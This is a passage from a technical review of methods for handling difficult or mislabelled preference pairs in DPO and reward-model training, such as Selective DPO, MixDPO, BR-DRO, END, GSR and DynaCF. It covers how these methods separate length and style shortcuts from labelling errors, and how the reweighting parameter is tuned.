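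No model scores a pair it trained on, so the ranking avoids memorised labels. The average loss correlated at about 0.93 with the average learned step. Training on the easy half in random order worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from excluding the hard pairs.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% → 27.1% | 12.5% → 28.9% | 10.4% → 17.0% |
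| Llama-3-8B | 18.2% → 24.9% | 15.5% → 25.3% | 15.9% → 24.1% |

The table shows win rates for DPO on all of UltraFeedback, then for Selective DPO. Selective DPO's gains are much larger than FocalPO's. Some of them come from longer answers, since the raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one for both models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer responses.

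They argue that the hard pairs are mostly beyond the model's ability, not mislabelled. To test this, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small and relatively clean dataset, and found no improvement. But flipping a set of labels makes it more accurate only if more than half are wrong, so a large minority could still be wrong. The test is also weaker evidence about UltraFeedback, where hard pairs did more damage and other researchers had already found labelling errors. The consistent learning order doesn't rule out mislabelling either, because a model should be slow to learn a clearly wrong label in every run.

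Gao and colleagues' examples show several kinds of hard pair. At 60% of the way up the ranking, around where performance began to fall, the labels looked right but the tasks took skill. In one pair, the preferred response added two large numbers correctly and the other didn't. At the top of the ranking, they judged some labels to be wrong. One prompt asked only for punctuation, yet the preferred response went on to describe the Pacific coast, while the rejected one just returned the line with punctuation. The preferred response announces a "detailed and long answer", so it may have been following an instruction that is no longer in the dataset. There are only three examples from each level, but they fit the idea that the main reason pairs are hard differs between levels of loss.

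An experiment with model size provides better evidence that some hard pairs are useful. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla data, adding the easiest pairs first. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. If the hardest third of the pairs were just mislabelled, larger models should not have benefited more from them than smaller ones. The exact percentages are less certain, because they come from curves fitted to ArmoRM scores.

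Dropping hard pairs can also remove skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to missing mathematical examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Training on the easiest 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 1 to 6 points.

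### Learning only from the preferred answer

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, argue that the DPO loss may be at fault rather than the pairs. They call a pair difficult if a language model gave its two responses similar ratings. The "small margin" in their title is this gap in ratings, not the margin of the model being trained.

The MixDPO paper compared models trained on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and those trained on pairs with smaller rating gaps did worse. A likely reason is that the two responses are so similar that making one less probable also lowers the probability of the other. MixDPO therefore uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then trains on the remaining 7,387 harder pairs by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred response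 and ignores the rejected one.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

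GPT-4.1 was the judge here, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier tables. MixDPO had the best AlpacaEval results for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Arena-Hard, it did worse than DPO with Llama-3-8B and almost the same with Mistral-7B, although Pang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

The extra training step seems to help. Supervised fine-tuning on the hard pairs clearly raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B compared with stopping after the easy pairs, and barely changed the raw win rate. But its success depended heavily on which pairs counted as hard. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, and a threshold of 1.5 reduced it to 3.8%, about where the model had started before any preference training. Rating errors could easily swap some pairs between the hardest tenth and the next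 hardest tenth, and when Pang and colleagues swapped the two tenths, the rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below DPO.

Their version of Selective DPO also raises doubts about how reliable the method's gains are. With Llama-3-8B, it nearly doubled the raw win rate but did not improve the length-controlled win rate. With the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A gap that large may well be due to unsuitable settings rather than a fault in the method, but it suggests that the original gains don't transfer easily.

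### Why more weight helped in one case and less weight in the others

These studies define hard pairs differently. Li and colleagues count a pair as hard if a model without the image gets it wrong and a model with the image gets it right, which points to a particular cause. FocalPO and Selective DPO use the loss of a full model, which can be high because of a shortcut conflict, a wrong label, a disputed preference or the model's lack of skill. MixDPO uses a rating gap, which may pick out close or disputed pairs. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating gaps hardly differed between their easy and difficult pairs, so Selective DPO and MixDPO may not be setting aside the same data. We can therefore infer little about other kinds of hard pair from a finding that one kind does harm.

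The studies also measured success differently. The multimodal models gained on datasets where the shortcut no longer worked and lost slightly where it still did. The DPO studies did not test on data where the shortcut no longer worked. They used language models or reward models both to label the pairs and to judge the final answers. If the labeller and the judge favour the same style, a model that learns this style will win more often, and one that unlearns it will look worse. Length control corrects for only one such preference.

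The earlier example with 10,000 pairs shows how dropping hard pairs could raise a win rate while making a shortcut stronger. Dropping the hardest half removes all 3,800 pairs that a length-only first-pass model misranks. Only about 10% of the remaining 5,000 labels are wrong, down from 20%. But every remaining label favors the longer response, so the final model has no reason to learn anything except length.

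Real models use more than length, so the effect would be weaker in practice. The evidence that it occurs is mixed. Selective DPO's longer answers fit the explanation, and so does its lack of a length-controlled gain with Llama-3-8B in the later study. But Gao and colleagues found large length-controlled gains, and in their data the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses varied little with difficulty.

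Some of the harm from hard pairs may also be specific to DPO. Likelihood displacement can make a correctly labelled pair damaging, and MixDPO's results suggest that some of these pairs are useful with a different loss. A reward model has no text probabilities to displace, so the same pairs might harm it less. The truncation experiment by Singhal and colleagues doesn't show whether this is true, because it probably removed the easiest pairs along with the most confidently misranked ones.

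## How can shortcut conflicts be told apart from wrong labels?

Raising the weight of every hard pair, or dropping every hard pair, treats shortcut conflicts and wrong labels alike. A formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) helps to show why the two need opposite corrections. Suppose the recorded label names response A with probability q. Training multiplies the loss by g⁺ when the label names A and by g⁻ when it names B. With the DPO loss, the margin in favour of A settles at

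log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g⁺ / g⁻)

The formula also holds for reward models that can fit each kind of pair separately. If JTT's first-pass model scores A higher, then g⁺ is 1 and g⁻ is λ, so the second term is −log λ.

Wrong labels call for a shift in the other direction. Suppose nine in ten careful annotators would choose A, but 20% of labels are flipped. Only 74% of the recorded labels will then be for A, and restoring the right margin would mean weighting them 3.2 times as much as labels for B. JTT instead gives more weight to labels for B whenever the first-pass model prefers A. This is right if the model prefers A only because A is longer, but it makes matters worse if the labels for B are mistakes. Telling these cases apart requires an extra assumption or extra data.

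### Simple groups and scattered mistakes

Photographs that conflict with a shortcut share a feature, such as a land background behind a waterbird, while randomly mislabelled photographs don't. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (Setlur et al., 2023) uses this difference in a method called BR-DRO. Like CVaR DRO, it puts weight on examples with high losses, but a second model, the adversary, must choose the weights by a simple rule.

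The adversary receives the features from the main model's last layer, together with the recorded label, and gives each example a weight u_i between 0 and 1. In one version it is a single linear layer with parameters v. If ℓ_i is the main model's loss on example i, c is a fixed threshold and β is a constant, the adversary tries to maximise

Σ u_i (ℓ_i − c) − β‖v‖²

while the main model tries to minimise Σ u_i ℓ_i. The two take turns. The first term rewards the adversary for finding losses above the threshold, and the second penalises large parameters. A rule like "labelled waterbird, with land in the background" costs little, whereas a rule that picks out 50 unrelated photographs would need large parameters. The other version replaces the linear layer with a small network and limits how much information about the example can pass through it, which is where the word "bitrate" comes from.

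With clean labels, this method does about as well as JTT and much better than CVaR DRO. The linear version reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4% on Waterbirds, 80.4% on CelebA and 68.9% on CivilComments, all within a point of JTT's results in the same tests. Setlur and colleagues also divided CivilComments into 72 groups, some defined by two identities at once. On these groups, the network version scored 62.9%, almost the same as group DRO (63.0%), so the adversary can evidently find groups that depend on more than one feature.

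BR-DRO's advantage over JTT appeared when some labels were wrong. When Setlur and colleagues flipped labels at random in Waterbirds and CelebA, BR-DRO had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than both JTT and CVaR DRO. On artificial data, JTT mostly upweighted the mislabelled points, while BR-DRO upweighted only the minority.

They also checked how accurately the adversary picked out the minority, taking the tenth of the training data with the highest weights as its selection. By late in training, BR-DRO's selection had higher precision than JTT's on both datasets and similar recall. Loosening the limit on the adversary brought precision and recall down towards those of CVaR DRO, which is good evidence that the limit made the selection more accurate. The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. Without them, the linear version's worst-group accuracy dropped to 68.9%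 on Waterbirds and 55.8% on CelebA, though JTT did even worse.

The central assumption is much less likely to hold for preference pairs. The natural input for the adversary is d, the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and a reward model's margin is a linear function of d. A linear adversary could therefore copy the reward model's ranking with the sign reversed and give high weights to the pairs that the model misranks. Once the features represent quality, a simple rule could also pick out the pairs whose label names the worse response. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that if the adversary can separate mislabelled points despite its limits, the main model will probably memorise noise. The same argument applies to image classifiers, so the good results there presumably depended on tightly limiting the adversary.

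A tighter limit helps separate real conflicts from wrong labels, but not completely. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, the rule "the shorter response is labelled as preferred" covers both the real conflicts and many flipped labels, so an adversary given only length can't separate them.

Human mistakes may also be more clustered than random flips. Annotators who skim might choose whichever answer is quicker to read, and tired ones might guess whenever both answers are long. If 35% of labels are wrong on pairs of long answers and 10% elsewhere, "both answers are long" is a simple group with a high loss, and BR-DRO would give it extra weight even though no reward model could fit it well. Mistakes that favour the longer answer would do less harm here, because a length-biased model has a low loss on them.

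### Uncertainty in place of error

If a model's prediction confidently contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, but if the prediction is uncertain, the shortcut and the real feature may disagree on that example. Oh and colleagues, whose experiments with flipped labels showed how badly JTT can fail, proposed entropy-based debiasing (END), which uses this distinction.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a preference pair with margin m, it is

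H = −σ(m) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(m)) log(1 − σ(m))

The entropy H is highest, at 0.69, when the margin m is zero. Reversing the label changes the sign of m but not H. Pairs with margins of −2 and +2 therefore have very different losses but the same entropy, 0.37.

END has three steps:

1. Train a first-pass model that is hard to mislead with wrong labels.
2. Select the training examples on which its predictions have the highest entropy.
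3. Add extra copies of these examples and train a final model in the ordinary way.

The first step needs the most care, because a model that memorises wrong labels may become uncertain about them as it does so. Oh and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the mean absolute error, which for a preference pair would be 2 − 2σ(m). At a margin of −2, the gradient weight is 0.21 with this loss and 0.88 with the usual one, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little influence. They also penalised overconfidence, added random noise to the training updates, and averaged the predictions of many copies of the model saved during training.

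They proved that, in the idealised problem where the examples with the highest losses are mostly mislabelled, the most uncertain examples are nearly always those on which the easy features help little. This holds at any flip rate below one half, and the share of flipped labels among these uncertain examples is no higher than in the data as a whole.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for END and for SSA, the method that infers groups from a small number of group labels.

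| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, END | Waterbirds, SSA | CelebA, END | CelebA, SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 82.6% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
| 30% | 81.8% | 74.7% | 77.8% | 63.2% |

END lost at most 5 points between clean data and 30% noise, a level at which JTT had collapsed on both datasets. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, at most 30% of the images END selected came from the minority groups, although 30% is six times their share of the data. On one of the drug datasets, where the noise was real, END lowered the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 0.79, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of ordinary training.

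The formula for weighted margins helps explain END's stability. END selects pairs without using their labels, so pairs of a given kind get the same extra weight whichever label they have. Then g⁺ equals g⁻, the second term is zero, and no amount of upweighting can reverse a ranking in a model flexible enough to fit each kind of pair. For the same reason, END can't correct a length bias by changing the balance of labels. It can only change which pairs matter most when the model can't fit them all.

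Annotators disagree about some preference pairs, a source of uncertainty that Waterbirds mostly lacks. Even a perfect model would be uncertain about these pairs, so END would select them first. In the relabelling of HH-RLHF described earlier, the labels on pairs with margins near zero looked almost random, so extra copies of such pairs would add mostly noise. END could also miss the conflicts that matter most, because a reward model that relies heavily on length will be confidently wrong when a good short answer is paired with a poor long one.

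Oh and colleagues suggest separating uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to the model. Comparing the saved copies could do this. If every copy gives a pair a margin of zero, they all make the same uncertain prediction. If half give it +2 and half −2, the average prediction is just as uncertain, but each copy's own prediction is fairly confident, so the uncertainty comes from the model. Subtracting the copies' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction gives 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. END used total uncertainty, so its results don't show how well separating the two would work.

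### A small set of trusted labels

If some labels are known to be right, a developer can check whether giving a training example more weight would improve the model's performance on those labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* describes a method, GSR, that needs a trusted "target" set with correct labels and known groups. GSR first trains a network on 90% of the training data, then retrains only the last layer on the remaining 10%, adjusting the weights of those examples over several rounds.

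Each adjustment uses an influence function, which estimates how the loss on the target set would change if training gave example i slightly more weight:

influence of i = −g_target · H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the example's loss, g_target is the gradient of the target loss, and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. A negative influence means more weight on the example should reduce the target loss. GSR calculates the influence on each group separately and prioritizes the groups with the highest losses. The curvature matters because the rest of the last layer adjusts when one weight changes. Leaving H out lowered average worst-group accuracy over four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%.

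GSR's average was slightly above group DRO's 82.0%, even though group DRO had group labels for all the training data. On MultiNLI, the text dataset where JTT's gain disappeared in later tests, GSR reached 78.5%.

The weights show why GSR loses so little accuracy when up to 40% of labels are flipped. On Waterbirds, nearly all the mislabelled minority images got weights close to zero, while most of the correctly labelled ones got higher weights than the majority images. Error sets do not separate these two kinds of minority image. The test was favourable, however, because the flips affected only the 10% of data used for the last layer, the network had already learned its features, and the target set remained clean.

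GSR could carry over with few changes, since a reward model's last layer is usually linear. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the more general idea to reward models. It sets initial weights using the model's uncertainty and disagreement between predictions, then refines them in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a reward model with the current weights, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to improve performance on a validation set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights human preference data for reward models, but chooses the weights to suit a target dataset.

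The validation set largely determines whether such a method removes a shortcut or preserves it. In the 10,000-pair example, a model that always picks the longer response matches 62% of the recorded labels. A model that follows the rough quality cue matches 59%, although the cue is right 65% of the time on both aligned and conflicting pairs. The length model scores higher because the longer response is usually better and a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the validation pairs came from the same annotators, the outer loop would favour weights that preserve the shortcut. The trusted set therefore needs reliable labels and enough pairs in which the shortcut favours the worse response.

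### Steering a reward model by benchmark losses

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench, which varies style separately from correctness, as the trusted set. They trained a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it that still fitted the training data well. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on part of RM-Bench rise and fall together across these versions, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on that part of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues call the size of this effect a susceptibility.

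They then set a target change in loss for each of the three parts of RM-Bench: a rise where style favours the correct answer, a fall where it favours the incorrect one, and a smaller fall where style is equal. They used the susceptibilities to calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should move the losses in those directions, and retrained the model from the start. In a second version, they set the three targets separately for five subject areas, making fifteen in all. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

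| Training | Style favours correct answer | Style equal | Style favours incorrect answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The three-target version's accuracy rose 14.2 points where style favours the incorrect answer and fell 14.0 points where it favours the correct one. Accuracy with equal style barely changed, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The 14.2-point gain was uneven, with accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

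The weights were mild by JTT's standards, with a standard deviation of 0.56 around a mean close to 1. They also corrected for more than length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected, with a much larger loss on RewardBench 2. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias of smaller and larger models from the same family without being recalculated, so they seem to reflect something about the pairs and not only the quirks of one model.

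A crude target can work against correct labels. As a side effect, accuracy on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when style favoured the correct answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The longer response in these pairs is better because it answers the question, but a target aimed against length treats the pairs as examples of length bias.

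Wrong labels could also gain weight under the three-part target. A flipped label on an aligned pair teaches a reward model to value both quality and length less. These two effects roughly cancel on benchmark pairs where style favours the incorrect answer, but both raise the loss where style favours the correct one, which matches the target. In a simple model with only these two features, the flipped pair therefore gets more weight than a correctly labelled aligned pair. Putting more emphasis on equal-style pairs in the target would reduce this risk. About 5% of the calculated weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs. A negative weight means that the reversed label should move the benchmark losses in the desired direction, but it doesn't mean that the original label was wrong.

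Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result, so the gain may also be less general than it looks. On RewardBench 2, a more independent test, both versions did slightly worse than ordinary training, although Wang and colleagues had consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings.

### Editing a response to expose the shortcut

A developer can test how much a reward model relies on length by shortening a response without changing its content and scoring it again. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test throughout training. It uses fixed rules beforehand to make versions of each preferred response with less formatting, padding or stock phrasing. Automatic checks discard versions that differ too much from the original or, for mathematics and code, change elements such as numbers.

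During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions against the same rejected response. Let m be the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit. The sensitivity of a pair is

s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits with m′ < 0)

where μ is a constant, and the pair's loss gets a weight of

max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose a long, correct answer has a margin of +1.5, and removing the padding lowers the margin to +1.1. The sensitivity is 0.4, so the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the margin does not change, the pair keeps its full weight.

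JTT raises the weight of pairs that the shortcut gets wrong, whereas DynaCF lowers the weight of pairs that the shortcut helps the model get right. Both affect the balance between long and short winners similarly, but they treat wrong labels differently. Under DynaCF, a mislabelled pair doesn't gain weight just because the model's prediction contradicts its label. DynaCF can also detect pairs in which an annotator wrongly preferred a padded answer, because removing the padding reduces the margin. JTT's error set misses these pairs.

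Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of reward model on HelpSteer3 and tested them on the same benchmarks as Wang and colleagues.

| Model and training | Style favours correct answer | Style equal | Style favours incorrect answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
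| 8 billion parameters, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 68.0% |

Accuracy rose less than with patterning where style is misleading, but it barely fell where style helps. It also rose where style is equal, so these models seem to have become somewhat better at judging content.

The weights had to be updated during training. When the team calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on pairs where style favours the incorrect answer was 38.5%, below the 41.3% of ordinary training. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and more frequent updates gave progressively better results. The team explains that an untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcut, so its sensitivities are misleading. There may be a second reason why updates help. Giving every label that names the longer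 response a fixed weight of 0.1, and every other label a weight of 1, would have the same effect as JTT with λ = 10, which would reverse the aligned pairs in the 10,000-pair example. With updates, the sensitivity falls as the model stops relying on length, and the weights return towards 1.

The second term of the sensitivity counts every edit that leaves the margin negative, even if the margin was already negative before the edit. A misranked pair whose correct answer is short can therefore lose weight, even though such pairs could help correct the shortcut. Comparing the margin's sign before and after the edit would avoid this.

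DynaCF also requires someone to decide in advance which features are superficial. Its rules cover length and formatting, the features that RM-Bench varies, so RM-Bench provides little evidence about how it handles other shortcuts. Edits can also make a response worse. If an explanation is useful because it is detailed, a large drop in margin after shortening is reasonable, but DynaCF still lowers the pair's weight. HelpSteer3 excludes many disagreements between annotators, so the experiment doesn't show how DynaCF behaves on noisier labels.

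### Pairs with no winner to get wrong

An edited response can also become training data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on tie training, a method from earlier work by Moya and others. A tie is a pair of responses with the same content but different superficial features. Training treats each response as the winner half the time, so there is no correct winner for an annotator to miss. If m is the margin between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

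−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This loss is smallest at m = 0, where the model scores both responses equally. Its derivative, ½ tanh(m/2), is zero there and approaches one half as the score gap grows. Because the two responses differ only in superficial features, training on ties directly discourages the model from relying on the shortcut.

Ties also avoid JTT's overshooting. For the imaginary reward model that detects only lists, adding an equal number of ties in which only one response has a list would lower the bonus from 0.64 points to 0.31. More ties would bring it closer to zero, but no number could make it negative.

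The new paper asks which ties to use, since making and training on many of them is expensive. Moya and colleagues start with a DPO model trained on the original pairs. They take preferred responses from the data, change their superficial features, and rank the resulting ties by the size of the model's margin. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed differences between the responses, they prove that a tie's expected effect on the shortcut is proportional to

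m × tanh(m/2)

A tie with a margin of 2 should therefore have about 12 times the effect of one with a margin of 0.5. Another version, which needs more compute, estimates each tie's influence directly from gradients and the curvature of the loss, much as GSR does. In experiments with simple models, neural networks and large language models, both kinds of selection needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on the shortcut by about the same amount.

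Selecting the ties with the largest margins is a way of upweighting hard pairs. If the ties are real, the large margins can't come from wrong labels. But a bad edit can create a false tie. If shortening a recipe deletes the oven temperature, for example, the two versions are no longer equally good, and a sensible model will strongly prefer the original. The selection rule would put this pair near the top of the list and then train the model to ignore the difference. A false tie is a kind of wrong label, so a large margin from a good reward model is again more likely to reveal a labelling error than a fault in the model.

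Human ties can't replace edited ones. When annotators call two answers "about the same" or split evenly between them, the answers usually differ in content as well as style. Training on such a pair would lower the score for whatever distinguishes them, including things that some people value. Edited ties have a related drawback, because they lower the score for length even when the longer answer tends to be better for reasons the model can't otherwise detect.

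### Labelling the error set again

The most direct way to tell whether the first-pass model or the label is wrong is to ask more people to judge the pair. Wang and colleagues say that industry usually addresses style biases through human and machine curation, but object that good preference data is expensive. Checking only the error set lowers the cost, as in the 10,000-pair example.

The length-only model's error set has 3,800 pairs, of which 1,400 have flipped labels. Suppose new annotators also err 20% of the time, independently of the old ones. Two of them judge each pair, and a third breaks the tie when they disagree, which happens 32% of the time. That takes about 8,800 judgements, or 440 hours at three minutes each. The majority is wrong on 10.4% of pairs. If the majority label replaces the old one, the whole dataset looks like this:

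| Better response | Label names the longer response | Label names the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Longer (7,000 pairs) | 6,854 correct | 146 wrong |
| Shorter (3,000 pairs) | 850 wrong | 2,150 correct |

Among the pairs whose label still contradicts the first-pass model, the share of wrong labels fell from 37% to 6%. The weight at which upweighting would reverse the aligned pairs rose from 4 to 47. Relabelling all 10,000 pairs in the same way would take 23,200 judgements and leave about 1,040 wrong labels, compared with the 996 left here.

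But relabelling only the error set creates a new length bias. The 600 flipped labels that agreed with the first-pass model remain, and the new annotators have wrongly overruled 250 correct labels that favoured the shorter response. A flexible model trained on this data with equal weights would give the longer response a bonus of 1.46 points, compared with none under the original labels. Upweighting the remaining contradictory pairs by a factor of 4.3 would cancel the bonus and give the better response a margin of 2.39 on both kinds of pair, up from 1.39 before relabelling. In practice nobody would know these numbers in advance, so some of the budget should go on relabelling a random sample of the pairs outside the error set.

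A smaller audit can show whether the full exercise is worthwhile. Relabelling 200 random pairs from the error set takes about 460 judgements and is enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often the majority rejects the old label.

All of this depends on the new annotators not repeating the first group's mistakes. If both groups hurry and choose by length, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. Giving the second group search tools and a way to run code should help, as it did in the Skywork experiment.

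Identifying a disputed pair takes more votes than identifying a mistake. Three annotators with a 20% error rate split on 48% of clear pairs, and three people drawn from a population divided two to one split on 67% of disputed pairs, so a single split vote is weak evidence of either a mistake or a dispute. A developer can keep all the votes and train on their proportions instead of the majority label. Training on a disputed pair then moves the model towards a margin that reflects how people are divided.

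## How can the weight be tuned and the result checked when no shortcut is labelled?

Even with better labels, a developer still has to choose λ and when to stop training the first-pass model, and needs a score to compare the candidates. JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They then repeated the choice using average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy under each rule.

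| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned on average accuracy, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and about 40 on CelebA. It fell below ordinary training, which scored 72.6% and 47.2% but was tuned on worst-group accuracy. Tuning on average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, both of which make the error set more likely to miss the conflicting images.

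### How small the labelled set can be

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on worst-group accuracy with only part of each validation set.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds set is 119 images, and a twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. The only large drop is on Waterbirds at a twentieth, although the paper's caption places it on CelebA. That twentieth is only about 60 images, of which roughly seven would show waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 14 points.

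These small sets were used only to choose from a short list of settings. For the text datasets, Liu and colleagues tried λ values of 4, 5 and 6 and first passes of one or two epochs. The best λ on both datasets was 6, the highest value they tried. For preference pairs, the range would have to extend much lower, because the weights that would balance length or list structure are between about 1.2 and 1.9.

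An advantage of preference data is that pairs that conflict with a shortcut can be common. If at least 35% of pairs conflict with length, a random sample of 300 contains over 100 of them, enough to estimate accuracy on that group with a standard error of about 5 points.

The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that this favours methods that rely on the validation set, and that building such a set takes annotations. Papers differ in how openly they account for this use of annotations. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) treats having group labels only for tuning and having none at all as separate cases. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to choose the final checkpoint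 of every method, including those designed to work without group labels.

### Why ordinary held-out pairs favour the wrong weight

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs and a rough cue to quality, that measure favours the length shortcut. The table shows how three measures would rank three values of λ. In the last column, pairs whose label prefers the longer response have the same total weight as pairs whose label prefers the shorter one.

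| λ | What the model learns | Match with recorded labels | Match with correct labels | Match with recorded labels, balanced for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the longer response | 62% | 70% | 50% |
| 1.5 | Follow the quality cue | 59% | 65% | 58% |
| 6 | Choose the shorter response | 38% | 30% | 50% |

A developer who tuned on ordinary held-out accuracy would not upweight any pairs. Correcting every validation label wouldn't change that, because length really does predict quality better than the cue does. A small re-annotated set therefore also needs extra conflicting pairs, or more weight on them.

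Balancing for length leads to the right choice of λ here, even with noisy labels. Counting words is easy, and the training data still needs no group labels. But the developer has to name length as the shortcut, so the method can only partly claim to work without labels. The λ chosen this way suits length, and another shortcut may need a different value.

Averaging the accuracies on the two halves is also safer than using the lower one. A model that judged quality perfectly would match 90% of the labels that favour the longer response but only 63% of those that favour the shorter one, because a larger share of the second set is mislabelled. Tuning on the lower accuracy would reward a model for giving up some correct rankings in the first set to fit wrong labels in the second.

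### Substitutes for a named shortcut

Worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues used when they had no group labels, is no substitute here because preference pairs have no meaningful classes.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh, 2024) infers groups in the validation data and tunes on the worst-performing one. The paper reports near-optimal worst-group accuracy without any group annotation. For preference pairs, one could split the validation set by whether the first-pass model agrees with the label. If that model ranks purely by length, this gives the same split as the length split above, without anyone having to identify length as the shortcut. If the model ranks every pair correctly, the group where it disagrees with the label contains only mislabelled pairs, and tuning on that group would favour the most harmful λ.

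Another option is to test several candidate shortcuts at once on questions with known answers, so that correctness doesn't depend on a preference label. Fein and colleagues tested hedging this way by adding an expression of uncertainty to right and wrong answers and comparing the scores. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five of their reward models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged.

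Such tests are most informative if the developer keeps some of them out of the tuning. If a λ chosen on length also reduces errors caused by jargon or hedging, the method has probably found shortcuts that nobody labelled. If only the length errors fall, correcting for length directly might have worked as well. When many features are checked at once, each group needs more pairs, because the lowest of, say, ten group accuracies partly reflects bad luck.

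Benchmarks from outside the training distribution, such as RM-Bench, help for the same reason. They break some of the correlations in the training data, but only for the features their makers chose to vary. Repeatedly using one benchmark to choose λ turns it into a tuning set, so the final test needs a different benchmark.

### Stopping time and regularisation change what λ does

Whatever score is used to choose λ, a value chosen under one training schedule may not suit another. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to how often a network answered "dog". Networks with different weights agreed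 on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

The loss shows why. When the margin m is large, the gradient weight of an upweighted pair is

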